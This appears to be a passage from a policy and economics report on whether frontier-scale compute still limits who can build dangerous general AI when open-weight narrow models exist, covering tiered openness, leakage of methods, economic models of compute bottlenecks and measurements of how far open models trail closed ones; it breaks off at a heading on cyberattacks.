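# Does Frontier-Scale Compute Still Limit Who Can Build Dangerous General AI When Weaker Models Are Open?

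## Open narrow models, the leakage objection and the reply from compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them. If it publishes them, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it. Many open-weight models are not open source in the usual sense, because their developers keep back the training data and the code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, treats the weights as the part that matters most for governance. Anyone who has them can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and pass on copies, and the developer cannot undo any of this. Licence terms do little to help. Meta's licence forbade military use, but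 its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work.

Some proposals for governing AI therefore sort models into those that developers may publish and those that they may not, an arrangement known as tiered openness. Özcan and colleagues would sort by demonstrated safety, so that even a strong general model could be open if its developer showed that the risks were under control. Another version sorts by scope. Narrow models, meaning models for a single domain, may be open, and general ones stay closed. Under that rule Google DeepMind could publish the weights of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The Chinese company DeepSeek could not publish a model like R1, a general reasoning model that does mathematics, writes code and analyses documents. (DeepSeek did in fact publish R1, early in 2025.)

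Sorting by scope is attractive because narrow models already do a great deal of good. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, argues that people could have nearly everything they want from AI without building human-level general AI. Biologists and chemists would get powerful tools but would still do the science themselves.

But the line between narrow and general is less clear than the example suggests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines narrow AI as a system for one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess. It counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt models of protein structure to other jobs, such as designing small ring-shaped peptides. Under this definition, a rule that kept only narrow models open would close the most natural example of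 a model that should stay open. Sorting models by domain would avoid this result, but a model that only writes computer code would then also count as narrow, even though AI researchers do much of their work in code.

### What training takes

Developers build a general model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns mainly to predict what comes next in an enormous body of data, and acquires most of its knowledge this way. Bengio and colleagues say this takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. In post-training, developers show the model worked examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. Training compute is the total arithmetic in both stages, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

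Distillation is a shortcut in which a developer trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $10,000 for tuning DeepSeek-V3 on reasoning that R1 had produced. That figure excludes V3's pretraining, the stage that uses the most compute. Distillation can bring a weaker model closer to the best existing model, but it cannot by itself produce a better one, because it needs a stronger model to imitate.

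"Compute" also covers several uses of the same chips. Companies use them for the final training run that produces the model they sell, for the many smaller experiments that show researchers how to design that run, and for serving users. A limit on the size of a training run mainly affects the final run, while a shortage of chips may first reduce a company's experiments. The total number of chips is a poor measure of how much compute goes to either. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that the US government could require companies to devote, for example, 70% of their compute to outside users and 25% to safety work with published results. Companies would keep all their chips, but only about 5% of their compute would remain for everything else, including developing the next model.

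A developer's binding constraint is the input it would gain most from having more of. A surplus of other inputs would not make up for the shortage. For a laboratory with idle chips but nobody who has managed a large training run, the binding constraint is experienced staff, and doubling its chips would change very little.

### The leakage objection

The people who most want to restrict AI do not object to building narrow models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods. The treaty would ban training runs above a compute ceiling worldwide, though a treaty body could approve exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars. It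 would also encourage work on drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling. Aguirre similarly allows for narrow tools. Neither work claims that the weights of narrow models are safe to publish, and both contain reasons to doubt it.

One reason is that abilities are hard to keep separate. Aguirre regards the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence as the danger, and warns that pushing hard on any one of them tends to raise the others. Keep The Future Human also recommends composite systems, in which no component comes close to human-level general AI but the whole is highly general and capable. Aguirre sees this as good news because people would stay in control of the whole. But if the components are open, anyone can assemble them without keeping people in control.

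A developer who publishes a narrow model in usable form also leaks methods, revealing at least its architecture and often much more. Scher and colleagues argue that AI improves through both more computing power and better algorithms, so a limit on one leaves the other free. Their proposed treaty would therefore restrict research on how to train general models, exempting applied research only where it does not advance general abilities. They would also place auditors inside projects that outsiders cannot easily tell apart from forbidden ones, which implies that narrow and general work can look alike.

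Open weights can also be a starting point for further training. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, but they think authorities can still prevent heavy modification. They therefore cap further training of existing models at a tenth of the ceiling for new ones. They also worry about AI that automates AI research, because it could find algorithms efficient enough to make up for a shortage of hardware. An open coding model, even a nominally narrow one, is an obvious candidate for automating that research.

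The objection is that an open narrow model gives outsiders components, methods, a trained starting point and perhaps a research assistant, which help them build the general system that the rule was supposed to keep closed. How much it helps must depend heavily on the model's domain. A team building an autonomous agent would get little help from a protein model but a lot from a strong coding model, so a rule that treats the two alike because both are narrow is hard to defend.

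### The reply from compute

A supporter of open narrow models can accept all of this and still reply that the leak matters little, because whoever collects the leaked help must still carry out a training run too large to hide, which governments can stop. This reply depends on four premises and fails if any is false.

| Premise | Who relies on it | Tested under |
|---|---|---|
| What is open falls short of dangerous general capability | Scher and colleagues, for models up to August 2025; Keep The Future Human, for tools no stronger than the best of early 2025 | Measurements of how far open models trail closed ones |
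| Closing the rest of the distance takes a training run above some size | Scher and colleagues; Keep The Future Human, which counts on compute caps to prevent superintelligence | What economic models say about when compute is the limit; Statistical studies of how much capability compute explains; Experiments on building general ability from open models; Reports of trailing developers training on closed models' outputs; Chip shortages |
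| Authorities can see and stop runs of that size | Scher and colleagues | Whether the training runs that remain can be watched |
| That size does not fall out of sight while the rule is in force | Anyone who defends the rule without also restricting research | Statistical studies of how much capability compute explains; Whether the training runs that remain can be watched |

Whether open models are still harmless enough depends partly on when the question is asked. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence simply by running. They put great weight on stopping before that changes. Once a model can cause a catastrophe through use alone, limits on training are no longer enough, and governments would also have to monitor how people use finished models. That monitoring would fail with open weights, because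 the model may be running on a machine no inspector knows about. A judgement from August 2025 also goes out of date quickly in this field, especially while open general models trail closed ones by months.

Scher and colleagues write in their draft treaty that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. They would prefer to limit the abilities directly, but no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they limit the number of training operations instead and set that limit low. There is evidence that training scale alone is becoming a weaker constraint. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. They add that distillation and methods for spreading a training run over many sites have made many projects less dependent on large central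 facilities.

Lifland and colleagues expect that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal. If they are right, a trailing developer's progress depends on what the leaders have already built as well as on its own chips. That weakens the idea that every newcomer needs the same fixed amount of compute. It also suggests that keeping the general models closed would itself slow other developers somewhat, provided that outsiders could not buy access and copy the answers.

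Large clusters are the easiest to detect. The treaty uses Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, as its unit. Scher and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 H100s easy to find and one with 10,000 probably easy as well, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Their treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 unmonitored because 16 chips would need about two years to reach the ceiling for training a new model. But the ceiling for retraining an existing model is ten times lower, so 16 chips would reach it in about ten weeks. Someone who starts from an open model's downloaded weights therefore has a much better chance of staying hidden than someone who starts from nothing.

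Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, do not accept the premise about time as things stand. They use an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a hundredfold fall takes a little over four years. A capability that needs 10,000 chips today would then need about 100, a number that is hard to detect, whereas 10,000 is probably easy. Single inventions can speed this up. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, gave a sevenfold saving, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues note that if the trend went on long enough, consumer computers would become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. This is their main reason for restricting research, which they say they do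 reluctantly.

A defender of tiered openness who leaves research free therefore has to accept that the reply from compute weakens over time. That may be tolerable for a rule meant to last three years, but it is a poor basis for one meant to last decades, which is how long a halt might need to last according to the treaty proposal. Leakage speeds up the weakening. Methods that spread along with open narrow models help a newcomer cover the remaining distance and also shrink the training run it needs, so the defender cannot treat leakage and the size of the run as separate matters.

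### The world measured and the rule proposed

Nearly all the evidence on these premises comes from a world in which strong general models, such as R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, are already open. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded their proposed ceiling by mid-2025, and the developers of many had released the weights. Özcan and colleagues found that, in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. The rule would allow only narrow open models, so present data bear on the proposal only indirectly and unevenly.

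Today's data can provide stronger evidence for the reply from compute than against it. If trailing developers still need very large runs to catch up, even with open general models to build on, they should find it harder under the rule, with only narrow models to build on. But if they catch up without very large runs, that would be little evidence about narrow models, because the open general ones may have provided all the help.

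Three things weaken this inference. Weights that are public now will stay public, so the rule would begin with a stock of open general models that nobody can withdraw, and experiments on those models remain directly relevant. Narrow models would probably also improve. Aguirre expects that companies barred from building ever larger systems would work on smaller, more specialised ones, and a narrow model from that future might leak far more than today's do. Finally, hardly anyone now has a reason to build a general system out of narrow parts when they can download a general model for free, so the fact that few people have done it is almost no evidence of how hard it would be.

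## What economic models say about when compute is the limit

Nobody has tried the proposed rule, so part of the argument about it has to rest on theory. Economists have built several models of how AI progress depends on chips, researchers and methods. They reach different conclusions about compute, in large part because they make different assumptions about how far good ideas can make up for missing chips.

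### Substitutes and complements

Suppose that a developer's research output R depends on its compute K and its researchers L. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for this:

R = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

γ is the weight on compute, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output.

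In a made-up example, both inputs have equal weight and start at one unit each, so R is 1. Multiplying the number of researchers by 100 raises output to about 30 if σ is 2, but to just under 2 if σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5, no number of extra researchers will raise output past 2.

The elasticity of output with respect to an input is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. Compute is the binding constraint when its elasticity is larger than that of any other input and output stays under a ceiling however much the other inputs grow. In the example with 100 units of researchers, 1% more compute raises output by 0.99% if σ is 0.5 and by 0.09% if σ is 2. So compute may severely limit a developer or barely limit it, with the same chips and staff, depending on the value of σ, which nobody can observe directly.

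Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted towards using more compute per employee between 2014 and 2024, as chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Their basic estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. To allow for the possibility that larger models need larger experiments, they then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

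Neither number is very reliable. There were only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of frontier experiments never changed. That is a serious problem because they were trying to estimate the effect of changing that number. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the findings inconclusive.

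Besides doing research, a developer must turn its methods into a trained model. Cunningham and colleagues set out the usual assumption that capability depends on effective compute, A × T, where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is training compute. If this is right, a developer with a tenth of another's compute can match its capability by using methods ten times as efficient.

The paper contrasts this with an extreme alternative, in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of a developer's algorithms and T is its training compute. If a developer has 10 units of compute, improving its algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles its capability from 50 to 100, but further improvement does nothing until it gets more compute. If its algorithms were already at 20, doubling its compute would raise its capability from 100 to 400.

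Under the usual assumption, a leaked method helps large and small developers in the same proportion, but under the alternative it may be worthless to a developer too small to use it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that partly supports the alternative. Most of the efficiency gains it could account for between 2012 and 2023 came from innovations that save a larger share of compute in larger training runs.

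That supports the reply from compute, but Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their employers were doing large runs. If governments stopped newcomers from doing large runs, those newcomers would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit small ones, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

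### Who gains when training becomes cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines what happens as each dollar spent on training buys more performance. Better hardware provides more operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from each operation. Together these can cut costs quickly. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021.

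Cheaper training lets more developers afford any given level of performance (the access effect) and lets each developer reach a higher level with the money it already spends (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet build a model with some ability X. As training gets cheaper, the large investor gets X first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has models with further abilities that the other two can't afford.

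If X is dangerous, governments that watch only the biggest spenders will see it early and have some time to prepare, but this will not stop X from spreading to others. In this model, compute therefore limits who has X only for a while.

Pilz and colleagues begin with three simplifying assumptions and later drop them. One is that everyone's spending stays constant. The leaders' spending has in fact risen sharply, which widens their advantage. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Another assumption is that everyone benefits equally from better methods, but leading companies now publish much less about theirs. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also gives evidence against this assumption, finding that proprietary techniques matter as much as shared ones for the efficiency of models below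 the frontier.

Pilz and colleagues' remaining assumption is that developers have only the models they train themselves. Open weights make this false. A rule requiring general models to be closed would make it true again, except for the general models already in circulation, so their economic model may describe the world under that rule better than it describes the present one.

The argument that compute is still the limit also has a gap for specialised models. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general models, but some could appear in specialised models that need little compute. Training AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Monitoring large training runs would not catch a narrow biological model that was dangerous in itself, so anyone who wants narrow models to be open needs another way to exclude the dangerous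 ones.

### Does the leaders' advantage shrink?

Large investors get there first in this account, but their advantage could still become unimportant. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that it will. A "meek" model is one that a developer trains on a small budget. They measure performance by loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and use an existing formula that relates it to training compute T:

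loss = 1070 × T^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, so the small developer's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year and the large one's about 14-fold. At these rates, the difference in loss between the two developers' models grows for a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years, the large developer spends more than 300,000 times as much as the small one, but its advantage in loss is less than half its peak.

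Under the same equations, the small developer falls almost six months further behind each year, and is nearly five years behind after ten years. The gap in loss still shrinks, but only because five years of progress eventually makes very little difference to loss.

So the answer depends on whether small differences in loss matter. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, from which a model can learn things it would not learn by predicting human text. They also note that a tiny difference in loss can hide a difference in an important ability, such as arithmetic, that affects few words in ordinary text. In a contest, a slight edge may also be enough to win almost every time.

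Their data are mixed too. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (short pieces of text), the best had come much closer to the best models at any price. But when they compared models of a fixed size with the best overall, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow. The price comparison also covers only the cost of running a model, and a model that is cheap to run may have been very expensive to train, so the comparison is weak evidence that poorer developers can train good models themselves.

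*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a sequel that all three worked on, shows that the result depends on how one measures performance. Take two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure meek if the difference between the developers' scores eventually goes to zero, and mighty if it does not. They prove that any measure with a maximum is meek, since both developers end up close to the maximum. A measure with no maximum is meek only if it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If a score rises with the logarithm of compute, the leader's advantage grows forever.

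Whether the gap between small developers and the leaders narrows or widens depends on how ability is measured. A model's success rate on one-hour programming tasks cannot exceed 100%, so small developers eventually come close to the leaders. The AI evaluator METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon has no maximum and seems to rise as a power of compute, so on this measure the leaders pull further ahead. In chess, for example, a cheap smartphone now beats the world champion, so the extra strength of the best programs is worthless for beating humans, even though those programs can still beat the smartphone.

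The right measure for dangerous general AI depends on the kind of harm. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some harms depend on a fixed threshold, such as when a model becomes able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. A developer on a fixed budget will eventually cross such a threshold, so limiting its compute only delays it. Other harms depend on relative capability, so a defender with a better model might stay ahead of an attacker indefinitely. However, Fogelson and colleagues warn that attack and defence may require different abilities.

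The argument that compute limits who can build dangerous AI concerns a fixed capability threshold. By the reasoning in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, limited compute can therefore delay developers from reaching that threshold, but it cannot stop them permanently while hardware and shared methods keep improving.

The theorems don't establish how much time it gains. They describe the very long run, and Fogelson and colleagues say the leaders may pull away for years before the gap closes. The theorems also assume that better methods reach everyone. Secrecy would slow the followers down, but they would still eventually catch up on a measure that has a maximum, as long as some progress reached them. Closing general models could make catching up take much longer, though leakage from narrow models would shorten the delay.

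### If compute growth slows

The arguments about meek models assume that compute will keep growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what would happen to time horizons if that growth slowed.

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and further improvements may become harder to find. Slower growth in compute therefore slows both the growth of training runs and the research that would make them more efficient. Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this Whitfill and colleagues derive that if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

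They then used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, under which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Under simple extrapolation, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029. The slowdown delayed this to 2033, and delayed 80% reliability on the same tasks by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

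Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share their methods but differ in compute, so comparing them roughly isolates the effect of compute. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, with some levelling off at the top. When they allowed for that levelling off, the slowdown delayed week-long tasks by seven years instead of two. When they added human researchers to their economic model, halving compute growth still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

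The dates are already outdated because Whitfill and colleagues started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months. According to METR's later figures, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, it has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or a little over four months. This also casts some doubt on the assumption of steady growth. The link between compute and progress is more useful than the dates, but its exact strength may have changed.

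A deeper objection is that Whitfill and colleagues assume experimental compute is the only thing that limits research. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. Tadepalli models the case they leave out. With chips and human staff fixed, AI can take over a larger share of research tasks and do more work per chip on the tasks it has taken over. Because the tasks are complements, the slower of these two improvements determines how fast research progresses. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations.

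As Tadepalli says, the 49% is not a probability, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Those ranges are wide, with estimates of how fast efficiency improves differing by a factor of ten. Tadepalli also leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments, which Whitfill and colleagues think matters most. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. They estimate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research 15% more productive. They put the recent gain at about 9% per point, even using a survey result they think is too high, but they expect it to rise. A compute limit might therefore fail in this way, and it would be unwise to base a long-lasting rule on the assumption that it cannot.

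A trailing developer can get around the slowdown more simply, by using methods that others have discovered. Whitfill and colleagues instead describe developers that make their own discoveries by running their own experiments. They estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, and that a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. If we put those figures into their equation, a developer whose compute never grows still doubles its time horizon about every 14 or 15 months, half the speed of the seven-month trend. This continues only while new methods keep reaching the follower in a form that works at its scale.

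### From compute to time

Two calculations give a feel for how long a shortage of compute might hold a developer back. The growth rates in both are assumptions.

In the first, two developers use the same methods, and one always has a tenth of the other's compute. Effective compute grows g-fold a year for both. The smaller developer reaches any given level once its effective compute has grown tenfold from where it stood when the larger one got there, so:

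lag in years = ln(10) / ln(g)

If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows sixfold, g is 24 and the lag is about 8.7 months. If compute only doubles each year and efficiency triples, g is 6 and the lag is about 15.4 months. Faster progress shortens the lag even though the smaller developer still has only a tenth of the compute.

One can also work backwards from an observed lag to the compute ratio that would explain it. A lag of four months would imply that the leader had only 2.9 times as much compute as the follower if g is 24, and 1.8 times as much if g is 6. If the leader was known to have ten times as much, the follower must have been gaining from something else, such as better methods, a downloaded model or distillation. A short lag is therefore not enough to show that compute is unimportant, because the follower may have had more compute than people thought.

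The calculation is also sensitive to other assumptions. If the leader's compute grew fourfold a year and the follower's threefold, with efficiency growing sixfold for both, the lag would lengthen by about a month every year. And if new methods work better in larger runs, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found, a developer with a tenth of the compute has less than a tenth of the effective compute. Either change would lengthen the predicted lag, making a short observed lag harder to explain by compute alone.

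The second calculation concerns a fixed capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. If efficiency improves by a factor of e each year, the compute needed falls tenfold in ln(10)/ln(e) years.

| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Sixteenfold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

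A government that set its compute threshold at exactly 10^26 FLOP would start missing this capability almost at once. With a threshold ten times lower, that would take between ten months and a little over two years to happen. The table leaves out cheaper hardware because it does not change the number of operations, but it lowers the cost of each run and makes it easier to do with fewer chips.

The right-hand column is less reliable than the middle one because it assumes the same yearly gain for smaller runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) raises the possibility that compute savings differ by level of capability. If methods save less in smaller runs, the second tenfold fall would take longer than the first, and the threshold would last longer than the table shows.

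Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues add that limits on compute might also slow the improvement of algorithms. This would help a worldwide cap on large training runs, because the cap would slow the progress that erodes it. It would help much less with a rule that only stops companies from publishing general models. The leading companies could keep doing larger runs privately, and any methods that leaked would keep lowering the compute that everyone else needs.

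## Measurements of how far open models trail closed ones

If effective compute grows between 6-fold and 24-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods should match the leader's capabilities about 9 to 15 months later. On most measures, the best open-weight models trail closed ones by less than that. Published estimates of their lag range from about two months to about ten, and much of the variation comes from how people measure it.

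### How to compute a lag

The research group Epoch AI estimated the lag in May 2026 using its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. On this scale OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158. For every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch went through the same steps:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those already released.
2. Compare it with the model that held the record at each earlier date.
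3. Find the latest date on which the record holder was not significantly better than the open model.
4. Count the days since that date.

The average over the whole period was four months.

The third step needs a rule for "significantly better" because every ECI score is an estimate. Epoch repeatedly draws random samples of the real benchmark scores, in which some scores appear several times and others not at all, and refits the index to each sample. This gives each model a range of scores. An open model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these refits.

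That rule favors open models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026. Its score of 151.6 was above GPT-5's but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out on November 18, 2025. By the scores alone, K2.6 was at least five months behind. But if it beat every record holder up to the end of January in 5% of the refits, it would count as level with all of them. Its lag would then run only from February 5, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and would be about two and a half months.

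Epoch reports that its average rises from four months to six if the open model's own score must be higher than the closed model's. Six months is probably the better single estimate of the gap. Four months is closer to a lower bound, which may be what a cautious government wants to know. The 5% rule also makes it easier for an open model to count as having caught up when it has been run on fewer tests, because its score then varies more between refits.

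Epoch also measured the capability gap on each day, which is simpler because it only requires subtracting one score from another. The gap averaged 8 ECI points (90% interval 7 to 11), roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. Comparison with the later figures is weak evidence that open models have been falling behind, because the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one covers five months. The point scale has also shifted, because every refit with new benchmarks moves the older scores. In October, Epoch described 7 points as about the distance from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, but in the May data those two models are less than 3 points apart.

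### When the clock starts and stops

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different scale, the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and a simpler rule. For each major open release, it measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well to the day the open model's weights became public. The rule makes no allowance for uncertainty, so even a one-point lead counts.

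| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The lag grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so it is smallest on release day. Epoch's average includes the waits between releases. If a new open leader appeared every three months, and each was two months behind on release day, Epoch's method would give an average lag of about three and a half months.

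Release dates are a little uncertain because some models come out in stages. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August but held back its weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Closed models have the same problem. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30 and to everyone else on October 13. A two-week difference in release date hardly matters when the measured lag is ten months, but it is more than a fifth of a 64-day lag.

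One can also start from METR's time horizons. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found that the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. To turn that into time, one asks how long closed models took to improve by that factor:

lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio) = 5.5 months × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

The estimated lag depends heavily on the doubling time. Using METR's figure of 131 days for the frontier since 2023, the same ratio would give a lag of about 3.4 months. Mozilla calls its own calculation simplified.

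Mozilla's fit also has open models doubling every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in less than a year. There is good reason not to believe such extrapolations. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis's main index since mid-2024 and found that it would reach zero around December 3, 2026. Dborin did not take the forecast seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind on another Artificial Analysis index.

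### Public tests and private ones

Developers know what the public benchmarks contain and can train their models to do well on them. If open developers do this more than closed ones, public benchmarks will make the lag look shorter than it is.

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks set a series of score thresholds on each, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each threshold. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. On both kinds, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

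Epoch AI acknowledges this limitation of its study and suggests the same cause, that open developers work harder at public benchmarks. So four months is probably too short, but 8 to 10 months may be too long. People who run private tests do not want to send their questions to the developer's servers, so they often use another company's copy of an open model, and some of those copies run badly. Some closed developers have also had access to questions on supposedly private tests. Both problems would make open models look further behind than they are.

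The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided the first of these problems by downloading the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and running them on its own servers. It checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model with closed ones on several kinds of test, including PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

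| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private, programming) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 60.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public, programming) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 87.1% |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (public, mathematics) | 98.6% | 100% | 97.1% |

GLM-5.2 was 36 points behind GPT-5.5 on the private programming test but 6 points behind on the public one. Z.ai's tuning to public tests could explain that, and so could the tests' difficulty. As models approach full marks, their scores have less room to differ, and on the mathematics contest there is no room left. The two explanations are hard to separate without a private test that is as easy as SWE-Bench.

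The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 had come out exactly two months earlier, so that would mean a lag of at most two months. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Across all its tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

The tests also go out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era of AI, so it is a mistake to measure the whole history of models on one fixed set of benchmarks. Open and closed models both end up scoring near the top of an old benchmark, which makes the lag seem to disappear.

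The gap between open and closed models varies even among current benchmarks. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 came within half a point of a leading OpenAI model on command-line tasks. On professional knowledge work, it was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5, meaning a grader comparing the two would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Most of these results come from the companies that sell the models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test that developers are unlikely to have trained for, which involves understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

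### Cyberattacks

The first premise of the reply from compute is that existing open models fall short of dangerous general capability. General indices test this indirectly, because many of their questions are about mathematics and science. Among dangerous abilities, cybersecurity has the most public measurements of open models.

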